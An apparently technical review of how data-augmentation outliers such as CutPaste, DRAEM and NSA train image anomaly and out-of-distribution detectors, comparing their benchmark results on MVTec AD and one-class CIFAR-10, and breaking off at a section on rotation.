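# Synthetic outliers from data augmentation for training out-of-distribution detectors: pixel-level and semantic-level shifts

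## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how augmentation makes outliers for them

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. A bottle factory might use it to find cracked bottles, and a website that collects photographs of dogs might use it to reject photographs of cats. Both have plenty of normal, or in-distribution, examples but few or no examples of the outliers they want to detect. Data augmentation, which makes new training images by altering existing ones, can supply these outliers. A researcher damages or transforms normal images and trains the detector to tell these synthetic outliers from the originals.

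Anomaly detection, novelty detection, one-class classification and out-of-distribution detection developed as separate fields with slightly different rules, but Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers used the names interchangeably. The main practical difference is whether the model must also sort the normal inputs into classes. Most detectors that learn from synthetic outliers treat all normal inputs as one group and only decide whether a new image belongs to it.

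### Learning a score from normal data alone

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, give a compact statement of the problem. Take the space of all natural images, and inside it a set $X$ of normal ones. The training data is a sample $S \subseteq X$, with nothing from outside $X$. From $S$ the detector must learn a function that gives any image a score. Their score is high for normal images; with the sign flipped, so that a higher score $s(x)$ means a more abnormal image, the decision rule is

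$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad s(x) > \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more outliers and also raises more false alarms. Golan and El-Yaniv leave the choice of threshold aside and judge only the score, as do many of the papers they compare themselves with.

Outliers to train on are hard to collect in manufacturing. *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) notes that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defects as possible, and that nobody knows beforehand which kinds of defect will occur. Even a factory that has kept many scratched parts can't assume the next defect will be a scratch.

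A network trained only on normal images can learn to output "normal" for everything, because that output is correct for every training image. Salehi and colleagues give the example of Deep SVDD, a 2018 method that pulls the representations of normal images (the vectors of numbers a network computes from them) towards a single point. After enough training, it maps every input to that point, including outliers. Adding synthetic outliers to the training data prevents this, because the network must then produce different outputs for the two groups of images.

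### AUROC

The usual measure of a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from one end of its range to the other. A more intuitive reading, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also use, is that AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input:

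$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{outlier}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big).$$

Suppose a detector gives three normal images the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two outliers the scores 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair an outlier with a normal image. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all three normal images, and the outlier at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

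No single threshold classifies all five of those images correctly. At 0.4, the detector catches both outliers but also flags the normal image that scored 0.6. At 0.7, it no longer flags that image, but it misses one of the outliers. AUROC averages over all such trade-offs, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about how a detector would perform in a factory. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an ordinary image classifier as a detector and measured an average AUROC of 89.3%, but with the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, it flagged 34.9% of the normal images. If one part in a thousand were defective, that would mean about 349 false alarms for each real defect.

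### Pixel-level, semantic-level and harmless shifts

*Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2024) divides outliers into two broad categories. A pixel-level outlier shows the same kind of object as the normal data but differs in its local appearance, such as a broken glass among intact ones. A semantic-level outlier shows something else, such as a cat in a dataset of dogs. In the paper, CutPaste, which cuts a patch out of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image, is meant to imitate pixel-level outliers, and rotation is meant to imitate semantic-level ones.

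Most of the literature instead distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the data as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes and the labels stay the same. In a semantic shift, $P(Y)$ changes, typically because a new class has appeared, and this necessarily changes $P(X)$ too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps nearly the same definitions but requires the distribution of labels given the input to stay fixed under covariate shift.

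Semantic-level shift is the same as semantic shift, but pixel-level shift is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues count industrial defects as covariate shift because a scratched bottle is still a bottle. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) likewise matches covariate shift with anomaly detection and semantic shift with the detection of novel inputs. But covariate shift also includes changes of style, camera or weather, and users normally want a model to keep working under these harmless shifts. A dog detector that flags a foggy photograph of a dog, for example, has made a mistake. The formula for covariate shift does not distinguish the fog from the scratch, because the difference depends on what the user cares about.

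Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a cleaner scheme that sorts images by how similar they are to the training data in appearance and in meaning. An image that looks different but means the same is "Shifted", one that looks similar but means something different is "Near OoD", and one that differs in both is "Far OoD". This works well for object classes but badly for defects. A bottle with a hairline crack looks almost exactly like the training images and is still a bottle, so the scheme classifies it as normal. Changing the label to "intact bottle" fixes this, but then the crack becomes a semantic shift. The division into pixel-level and semantic-level shifts is therefore useful shorthand, but it depends on which labels are used.

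Harmless shifts matter because detectors often react to them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors at the time were meant to detect new classes but relied heavily on covariate shift, so they were liable to flag normal images whose appearance had changed. A simple statistical model of low-level image features detected covariate shift almost perfectly, which suggests how a detector could do well on an easy test without learning much about the objects in the pictures.

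Researchers test for this weakness by altering benchmark images in ways that should not matter. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) trained detectors only on clean images, then changed the brightness and contrast of the test images and added blur and noise. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) recoloured the backgrounds behind objects and put a border around pictures of textures. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of an industrial benchmark with random textures but left the defects unchanged. The performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

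If the alteration used to make synthetic outliers resembles a harmless change, training on them teaches the detector to raise false alarms. Mirzaei and colleagues include Gaussian noise and blur among the augmentations they use to make outliers, but they also list noise and blur among the corruptions that a good detector should withstand.

### From ignoring a transformation to noticing it

In ordinary training, augmentation teaches a network invariance, which means giving the same answer when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label. For example, someone building a dog breed classifier might add mirrored, cropped and recoloured copies of every photograph, each with the same label as the original.

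Training with synthetic outliers can use the same alterations but labels the results as outliers. Researchers have used Cutout, which blanks out a small rectangle of an image, in both ways. As an ordinary augmentation, it improves classifiers by making them insensitive to missing regions. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to tell images with a blanked-out rectangle from untouched ones, and did the same with their own patch-pasting augmentation. A hard augmentation is a transformation strong enough that its result counts as an outlier and not as another view of the same normal image.

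The simplest way to train on such images is a binary classifier. Normal images get the label 0 and altered ones the label 1. Write $A(x)$ for the altered version of a normal image $x$, and $g(x)$ for the probability the network assigns to "altered". The loss that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log(1 - g(x)) - \log g(A(x))\big],$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the normal training images. This is the objective of Li and colleagues, with the cross-entropy written out. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). One that gives the normal image 0.1 and its altered copy 0.8 has a loss of about 0.33. (Mirzaei and colleagues reverse the labels, so that normal is 1, which makes no difference to the method.)

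It is worth asking what a perfect solution to this problem would look like. Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal images and $q(x)$ the density of altered ones. With equal numbers of each, the output that minimises the loss is

$$g^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)} .$$

This value is close to 0 where normal images are common and altered ones rare, and close to 1 in the reverse case. For a picture that resembles neither, both densities are near zero, so the loss barely constrains the output. A real network's output for such a picture depends on how the network extrapolates. Real outliers may well be pictures of this kind, so a low training loss alone is not evidence that the detector will catch them.

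In practice, a single training run usually includes both sorts of augmentation. Li and colleagues apply small shifts and colour changes to both normal and altered images, so the network learns to ignore those changes and notice the pasted patch. The designer therefore decides, for each transformation, whether it counts as harmless.

Once training is over, the classifier's output can serve directly as the outlier score. Li and colleagues do something else: they discard the final classification layer, compute the representation $f(x)$ of each normal training image, and fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the results. The score of a new image is then, up to a constant factor, its squared distance from the centre,

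$$s(x) = (f(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu),$$

in which a deviation counts for more along directions where normal images vary little. The synthetic outliers shape the representation, and the normal images alone set the standard against which the detector measures new inputs. This goes some way towards meeting the worry about extrapolation, since a strange image need not look like a synthetic outlier to get a high score. It does still need a representation that differs from the normal ones, and training does not guarantee that.

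Altered images have two other common uses. Golan and El-Yaniv train a network to predict which of several dozen geometric transformations was applied to a normal image. They treat a new image as abnormal if the network's predictions on its transformed copies are unlike those for normal images. The second use is in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give paired images (positives) similar representations and other images (negatives) dissimilar ones. Methods such as CSI, from 2020, use hard-augmented copies of normal images as the negatives.

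### The two benchmarks that recur

MVTec AD, the dataset of Bergmann and colleagues, is the usual test for pixel-level shifts. Its 15 categories are ten kinds of object, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The training set has 3,629 images, all free of defects. The test set has another 467 defect-free images and 1,258 defective ones, which cover 73 types of defect. The dataset's makers produced the defects by hand, physically damaging the objects to imitate industrial faults. The defects include distorted or missing parts as well as scratches and dents, so pixel-level shifts are not limited to surface marks.

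Each category has its own detector, and the headline figure is the average over all 15 categories, a convention that *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still follows. Some categories are very small. The toothbrush category has 60 training images and a test set of 12 good toothbrushes and 30 defective ones. These form 360 pairs of one good and one defective toothbrush, so ranking a single pair in the wrong order changes the category's AUROC by almost 0.3 points.

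Object pose and lighting also affect which augmentations make sense on the dataset. Bergmann and colleagues photographed some objects in a roughly fixed pose (toothbrushes, capsules, pills) and others at random angles (screws, hazelnuts, metal nuts), so a rotated screw is normal. They also tightly controlled the lighting, which makes the dataset of little use for studying harmless shifts. Scores on it are now close to the maximum. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) cites an image-level AUROC of 99.8%. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, has since released a successor, MVTec AD 2, whose test images include lighting conditions that may be absent from the training data.

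The standard test for semantic-level shifts is one-class CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers pick one class as normal, train on its 5,000 training images, and test on the full test set, where the 1,000 images from that class are normal and the 9,000 from the other nine classes are outliers. They repeat this with each class in turn and average the ten results. Golan and El-Yaniv used this protocol, as did much later work.

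Bergmann and colleagues objected that the outliers in tests of this type differ a great deal from the normal data. Success at telling ships from cats therefore says little about success at finding a small flaw. Results from a comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues support this. PatchCore, a 2021 detector that compares patches of a new image with stored patches from normal ones and uses no synthetic outliers, scored 99.6% on MVTec AD but 67.2% on one-class CIFAR-10.

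The kind of shift may not explain every such gap, however, because the benchmarks also differ in resolution (at least 700 pixels a side versus 32), in the number of normal training images (60 to 391 versus 5,000) and in how much the normal images vary among themselves. Any of these differences could favour one method over another.

### Outlier exposure

The main alternative to making outliers is to borrow them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure, in which the detector trains on outliers from a separate, real dataset that has no overlap with the outliers in the test. For a model $f$ that already has some task with loss $\mathcal{L}$, such as classifying normal images, the new objective is in essence

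$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big],$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the normal data, $D_{\text{OE}}$ the borrowed outliers and $\lambda$ the weight on the second term. For a classifier, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the known classes. A confident answer then suggests a normal input, and an undecided one an outlier.

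Training with borrowed outliers raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes together as the normal data and a huge collection of small web images as the outliers. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The training also helped detect outliers quite unlike the borrowed ones. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis.

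Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using images distorted with noise as synthetic outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. This is an early example of the extrapolation problem described above, but they report it only briefly and for one crude augmentation, so it is weak evidence against synthetic outliers in general.

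*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) considers a simpler, supervised version of outlier exposure, which uses the binary objective described earlier but with borrowed images instead of altered ones. Its results challenged the assumption that image anomaly detection needs anything more specialised. However, the paper also found that random natural images are not very informative outliers for MVTec AD, and that the approach struggles in general when anomalies are subtle. A network can learn to tell photographs of bottles from photographs of beaches without learning anything about cracks. Li and colleagues describe CutPaste as a form of outlier exposure that addresses this difficulty, because an image with a pasted patch keeps most of the normal image's structure and is much harder to distinguish from it than a photograph of something else.

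## The case for local edits such as CutPaste

Many manufacturing defects break the continuity of a surface or pattern, such as a crack in a smooth surface or a bent wire in a grid. Supporters of local edits infer that a network trained to detect broken continuity will also detect real defects it has never seen. On this view, the training outliers can be crude, because the network doesn't need to learn what any particular defect looks like.

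Li and colleagues designed CutPaste on this reasoning. They conjecture that whole-image transformations such as rotation teach a network about objects but little about regularity, meaning continuity and repetition. In their tests, rotation scored only 73.1% on MVTec AD. They admit that a pasted patch is easy to tell from a real defect.

### How CutPaste works

The detector for each product starts as a ResNet-18 (a small, standard image network) with random weights. The normal training images are 256 pixels a side. CutPaste turns one of them into an outlier as follows:

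1. Pick a patch area between 2% and 15% of the image. A square patch would measure between about 36 and 99 pixels a side.
2. Pick an aspect ratio between 0.3 and 3.3, so that the patch can be up to about three times as long as it is wide.
3. Cut a patch of that size and shape from a random place, and slightly change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This is the colour jitter.
4. Paste the patch at another random place in the image, with no blending at the edges.

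The result contains only material from the product, but some of it is in the wrong place and has a visible seam around it. The network learns to distinguish these images from unedited ones using the binary loss given earlier.

Li and colleagues also made a variant for thin defects, CutPaste-scar. It cuts a strip 2 to 16 pixels wide and 10 to 25 pixels long, rotates it by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and pastes it into the image. The largest strip covers about 0.6% of the image. An older augmentation, called scar, uses a strip of random colour instead of a strip of the product.

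The full method trains on both kinds of outlier and has the network sort images into three classes. Write $P(x)$ for a normal image $x$ with a pasted patch, $S(x)$ for the same image with a pasted scar, and $g_k$ for the probability the network gives to class $k$ (0 for normal, 1 for patch, 2 for scar). The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{3-way}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log g_0(x) - \log g_1(P(x)) - \log g_2(S(x))\big].$$

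Putting patches and scars into a single outlier class gave 94.3% on MVTec AD, against 95.2% with three classes (normal, patch and scar). Li and colleagues suggest that patches and scars differ too systematically in size and shape to share a class. However, the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the single outlier class did slightly better on textures.

The final score comes from the Gaussian fitted to the features of normal images, not from these class probabilities. Li and colleagues chose a single Gaussian because a more flexible density estimate needs more examples than these small categories contain.

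### Results on MVTec AD

The table gives mean AUROC in per cent over five training runs from scratch, for the averages and some individual products.

| | Cutout | Random-colour scar | CutPaste | CutPaste-scar | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 categories | 71.3 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Textures | 64.9 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Objects | 74.5 | 81.3 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 94.3 |
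| Carpet | 35.3 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Grid | 57.5 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 95.5 | 99.9 |
| Cable | 80.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Screw | 17.6 | 11.3 | 54.4 | 83.7 | 86.3 |

In 2021 the three-way version of CutPaste beat the best earlier method that learned from scratch, which had reached 92.1%. This was a success for a simple method, since the network was trained without any real defects.

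The pattern in the averages does not hold for every product. Large patches work poorly on carpet and thin scars work well, while the reverse is true for cables, where adding scars to the training made the detector worse. The detector trained with random-colour scars did not learn to recognise damage to screws. It did far worse than guessing, rating a good screw as more abnormal than a defective one in nearly nine pairs out of ten.

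CutPaste can also adapt a network that already has good features. Li and colleagues took an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on the three-way task. The average score rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, mostly because of gains in a few categories, such as pills, which rose from 81.9% to 91.3%. With features from a better-chosen layer, the network scored 96.8% before CutPaste training and 97.1% after, so the synthetic outliers added much less.

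### Why the filling of the patch matters

Cutout and CutPaste both alter a rectangle of the image, but their scores differ by almost 20 points. Li and colleagues investigated this gap by keeping the rectangle and varying its contents.

| Filling | Textures | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (standard Cutout) | 64.9 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| Mean pixel value | 65.5 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Random colour | 70.5 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
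| Confetti noise (a colour change to a local patch) | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Patch from elsewhere in the image (CutPaste) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

They argue that a network learns shortcuts when the outliers are too easy to detect. To find a grey rectangle, it only has to look for a region with no variation, which a very simple image filter could do. Once it has learned such a rule, the loss is close to zero, and little training signal remains for learning what the product's surface normally looks like. A patch of real material has plausible colours and grain, so the network has to compare the patch with its surroundings.

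This is plausible, and the averages rise as the fillings get closer to real material. But it is still an inference from final scores, because the experiment doesn't measure which cues each network used. The rise is also uneven. The last step, from Confetti noise to a real patch, adds 13 points, twice as much as all the earlier steps together, and on objects Confetti noise did slightly worse than a plain random colour.

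Outliers can also be too hard to detect. On a repetitive texture, a moved patch may be nearly invisible, which leaves the network little to learn from. Colour jitter helps by making the patch stand out. The three-way method scored 96.2% on textures with no jitter and 97.5% with three times the default amount, while scores on objects barely changed. The maximum patch size mattered less. Varying it from 10% to 30% of the image changed the overall average by at most half a point.

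### Evidence that the training generalises

A good score on MVTec AD could mean only that the pasted patches happen to look like the defects in that dataset. Li and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation.

Li and colleagues plot the network's features using t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. Images with pasted patches hardly overlap with real defects in the plots, but both lie apart from normal images. They conclude that CutPaste simulates real defects imperfectly, but that learning from it still generalises. The network was trained to separate pasted images from normal ones, so the informative result is that real defects are also separate from normal images. However, a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to the distance between groups, so it can't establish how much the network's features differ between pasted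 images and real defects.

The other evidence for local edits comes from a test on new synthetic defects. Li and colleagues pasted handwritten digits, squares, ellipses and hearts onto normal product images, and filled the shapes with random colours or pieces of natural photographs. The CutPaste detector averaged 98.3%, compared with 81.5% for a Cutout detector. The difference was largest on the digits, where they scored 96.1% and 52.3%. CutPaste training included no hearts, digits or flat colours, so the network had not simply memorised rectangles or the statistics of their contents.

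But every outlier in this test is also a piece of foreign material with a sharp edge, pasted over a normal image, like the outliers used in training. A network that had learned only to find the edges of pasted material would be expected to do very well. The test shows that the detector can handle new shapes and fillings, but not whether it can detect a different kind of defect.

Li and colleagues found that their defect maps failed on images including cables with a missing component, metal nuts lying face down, transistors out of position and tiles with a dye stain. In most of these, each small region could pass for normal material, and the fault is in how the parts are arranged. For products in a fixed pose, Li and colleagues detected missing and displaced parts better by fitting a separate Gaussian at each position in the image. This improvement comes mainly from knowing where normal parts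 belong, not from the pasted patches.

*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of synthetic data for inspection, treats the central question for the whole approach as whether the boundary a network learns from synthetic defects transfers to the mechanisms that cause real ones. The mechanisms it lists include scratches and dents, as well as missing components, failed soldering and assembly errors.

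### DRAEM: noise-shaped damage and a repair network

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, took the claim that outliers may be crude further than Li and colleagues had. Their method, usually written DRAEM, makes damage in irregular blotches. It generates Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics, and keeps the regions above a random threshold as a mask $M$. It then takes a texture $A$ from an unrelated collection of texture photographs, alters its colours or sharpness at random, and blends it into the normal image $I$ inside the mask:

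$$I_a = (1 - M) \odot I + M \odot \big[(1-\beta)\, I + \beta A\big],$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\beta$ is an opacity that varies at random between 0.1 and 1. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the product and 200 in the texture, an opacity of 0.1 gives 110, a faint stain, and an opacity of 1 gives 200. The faint cases are there on purpose. Zavrtanik and colleagues want outliers that are only just outside the normal data, so that the network draws its boundary tightly.

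The larger change is in the detector, which has two networks that train together. A reconstruction network receives the damaged image and learns to output the undamaged original. A segmentation network then receives both the damaged image and the reconstruction, and outputs a map of which pixels are abnormal. The image's score is the highest value in that map after smoothing. Because the segmentation network receives both versions, it can learn how large a difference from normal counts as abnormal, and has less need to learn what the fake damage looks like.

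DRAEM scored 98.0% on MVTec AD in 2021. Zavrtanik and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed or changed. Replacing the textures with flat random colours lowered the score to 96.2%, and replacing the noise-shaped masks with rectangles lowered it to 96.9%. Fewer than ten texture images were enough for good results. The score fell further, to 93.9%, when they removed the reconstruction network and trained the segmentation network alone. They attributed this drop to the network overfitting to the appearance of the simulated damage when it has no repaired image to compare against. Flat colours work fairly well here but badly in CutPaste-style training, as the fill-in experiment showed, so how much realism a synthetic outlier needs seems to depend on the detector trained on it.

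Missing parts were still hard to detect. When a transistor's lead had been cut, DRAEM responded only to a small area around the cut, because the background visible in place of the lead was common in the training images.

### NSA: patches without seams

*Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021), by a different group of researchers, treats the seams as the problem. It points out that many medical abnormalities, unlike cracks and scratches, have no sharp edges, so a network that overfits to the obvious border of a patch may miss them. Its remedy, Poisson image editing, became the basis of Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA), which Schlüter, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021).

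Poisson editing copies the changes within a patch and not its absolute brightness. Let $\Omega$ be the region to fill, $g$ the source patch and $f^*$ the image that receives it. The new content $f$ is the solution of

$$\min_f \iint_\Omega |\nabla f - \nabla g|^2 \quad \text{with } f = f^* \text{ on the edge of } \Omega .$$

In one dimension, suppose the patch has brightness values 40, 50, 40 and its surroundings have brightness 100. Blending keeps the patch's rise and fall of 10 but shifts its values to 100, 110, 100, which removes the seam at its edges.

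NSA takes its patches from a different normal image of the same product, resizes them, and moves them to a new location. It also checks that the patch and its destination both contain part of the object, which avoids pieces floating in an empty background. The labels are graded as well. If blending changes a pixel by an average of $\Delta$ across the colour channels, the pixel's label is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Delta - y_0)}} \quad \text{where } \Delta > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ elsewhere},$$

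with constants $k$ and $y_0$. A patch that nearly matches what it covers therefore counts as only slightly abnormal.

Schlüter and colleagues compared several recipes on MVTec AD using one network design, which marks abnormal pixels directly, without a Gaussian stage or a repair network. Foreign Patch Interpolation, which fades in a patch from the same position in another image, scored 81.9%. Poisson Image Interpolation, which differs mainly in the blending, scored 88.9%, so removing the seams seems to add about seven points. NSA, which also moves and resizes the patches, reached 95.9% with yes-or-no labels and 97.2% with graded ones, so much of the benefit came from variety. Schlüter and colleagues think the Poisson interpolation outliers were often too subtle and might pass for normal variation.

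CutPaste patches in the same network scored 84.5%, far below the 95.2% of the full CutPaste method. The comparison changes several things at once and uses a reimplementation of CutPaste, but it suggests that much of CutPaste's ability to generalise comes from the Gaussian stage. On chest X-rays, the same CutPaste detector scored not far above chance, at 59.8% for male patients and 56.2% for female patients, while NSA scored about 93% for both. The X-ray results are the clearest evidence against a broad reading of the continuity argument, because training on hard edges did little to help the network find disease.

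Schlüter and colleagues also dispute DRAEM's claim that realism is unimportant. They note that flat colours made DRAEM noticeably worse at locating defects, though its detection remained good. They add that a varied collection of textures may overlap with real defects by accident, and that DRAEM without its reconstruction network (93.9%) does worse than NSA. These points are fair but don't refute the claim made by Zavrtanik and colleagues, who proposed the reconstruction network so that realism would matter less.

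NSA detected some faults quite unlike its training patches, including white writing on hazelnuts, misplaced transistors and stained tiles. But Schlüter and colleagues say that it fails on subtle defects very different from the synthetic ones, and they advise against relying on its output alone.

### How the methods rank now

Papers that introduce a new outlier recipe usually introduce a new detector along with it, which makes their scores hard to compare. *ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by combining 12 outlier recipes with four detectors on five industrial datasets. The table gives the best image-level AUROC across the four detectors for each of five recipes.

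| Dataset | Cutout | CutPaste | CutPaste-scar | NSA | DRAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 88.0 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| BTAD (three products from real factories) | 88.0 | 96.4 | 88.5 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| VisA (12 categories, some with several objects per image) | 79.6 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| MPDD (metal parts from several angles) | 92.2 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
| MTD (magnetic tiles) | 74.5 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 94.7 |

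DRAEM's recipe scored highest in this group on four of the five datasets. DeSTSeg, a later method that also puts external textures into Perlin-noise masks, did about as well, and the two had the highest average scores of all 12 recipes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the masks. CutPaste, Cutout and their relatives generally scored lower, but CutPaste had the best score of all 12 on BTAD, where the textures are simple and uniform. No recipe was best on every dataset. Most mixtures of recipes beat the best single recipe in them, and the proportion of outliers in the training data made little difference.

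The ranking is biased toward noise-mask recipes, because three of the four detectors (DRAEM, DeSTSeg and MemSeg) came with such recipes and Zhang and colleagues kept each detector's default settings. They note that detectors tend to do best on MVTec AD with the recipes their designers intended. They did not test the two-stage CutPaste detector with its Gaussian score, which may be why thin scars did worse than large patches, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. The benchmark is good evidence about which outliers to use when training a segmentation network, but weaker evidence about CutPaste as a complete method.

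Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more realistic outliers make better detectors. They compared synthetic defects with real ones on six standard measures of image quality and found little relation between these measures and detection performance. The Inception Score, which rises with variety as well as quality, came closest to being an exception, with correlations of 0.60 on MVTec AD and 0.69 on VisA. With only 12 recipes, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

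Other researchers put more weight on realism. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis*, reviewed 64 methods and placed CutPaste, NSA and DRAEM in the hand-crafted family, which needs no training to produce outliers and very little compute. They rate the realism of CutPaste and NSA as low and that of DRAEM's type as medium, and recommend CutPaste and NSA for quick, lightweight augmentation. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images*, criticise all three for artefacts: hard seams in CutPaste, interpolation errors in NSA, and textures in DRAEM that match no industrial defect. But they still use DRAEM-style outliers for the first stage of training, pre-training their own detector on a large volume of them before fine-tuning it on 300 images from a generative model.

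CutPaste is now used mainly as a baseline for others to improve on. *Improving Anomaly Detection with Foundation-Model Synthesis and Wavelet-Domain Attention* (2026) replaced its large patches with defects from a generative model, restricted its scars to the object, and added an attention module. Together, these changes raised average AUROC by 4.77%. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from better outliers. Zhang and colleagues compared DRAEM's recipe with MemSeg's, which restricts damage to the object, and found no significant benefit from the restriction.

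### A test on factory containers

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on photographs of reusable plastic containers. These are harder than MVTec AD because normal containers may also be worn and discoloured. Three detectors that use Perlin noise, DRAEM, SuperSimpleNet and DSR, scored between 87% and 90% without training on any real defects. A plain classifier trained to distinguish DRAEM's synthetic defects from normal containers scored 65%.

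The exact look of the synthetic damage hardly mattered. Wahyudi and colleagues tried ten kinds of noise and pattern, from Perlin noise to checkerboards, and none performed reliably better or worse than Perlin noise. Matching the size and position of the damage to real defects didn't help the three detectors either, and SuperSimpleNet dropped to 42% because the masks had become too small for it. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for detectors of this type, synthetic defects apparently only need to differ from normal samples. But none of their recipes came close to real defects, so the experiment can't show whether truly realistic ones would help.

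The gap between 65% and almost 90% fits the earlier results for DRAEM without its reconstruction network and for CutPaste without its Gaussian stage. In each case, the crude outliers worked much better when the detector also had some model of normal images to compare against. The plain classifier was also simpler in other ways (it was a logistic regression on pretrained features), so the lack of such a model may not explain the whole gap.

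Wahyudi and colleagues also measured how far the synthetic defects were from the real ones. In the classifier's feature space, let $d_{\text{syn}}$ be the average change that synthetic damage makes to an image, and $d_{\text{real}}$ the average difference between defective and normal images. The angle between them,

$$\theta = \arccos \frac{d_{\text{syn}} \cdot d_{\text{real}}}{\|d_{\text{syn}}\|\,\|d_{\text{real}}\|},$$

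is 0° if both kinds of damage change the features in the same direction and 90° if the changes are unrelated. It came to 42° for MVTec AD textures, 65° for its objects and 73° for the containers. A classifier that trained on synthetic defects alone scored 99.5%, 87% and 70% on the three groups (the last with the size-matched recipe), so a larger angle went with a lower score.

Three groups are very few to draw conclusions from, and part of each angle is noise. When Wahyudi and colleagues split the real defects into two halves, even those halves pointed in different directions. The excess over that baseline is nearly the same for textures (27°) and objects (28°), although their scores differ by more than 12 points. The excess for containers is much larger, at 50°.

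## The case for whole-image transformations such as rotation

To tell whether a photograph of a dog is the right way up, a network has to learn something about the shape of dogs, such as that the legs go underneath and the ears on top. Supporters of whole-image transformations think this also helps the network detect images of other classes, because a ship, for example, has no legs or ears where a dog does. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) give the example of a zebra in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. A network can recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but the stripes look much the same upside down, so the network has to use the animal's shape to work out which way up the picture is.

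Rotating an image by 90 degrees keeps its colours and textures but moves all the object's parts, whereas CutPaste changes the surface in one place and leaves the object's layout intact. Rotation also adds no seam that a network could use to identify the outlier. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) argues for training on outliers of this kind, which keep most low-level features of the normal data but change its high-level meaning.

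Researchers have used rotation both as a puzzle, in transformation prediction, and as a source of outliers, in contrastive methods such as CSI.

### Rotation as a puzzle

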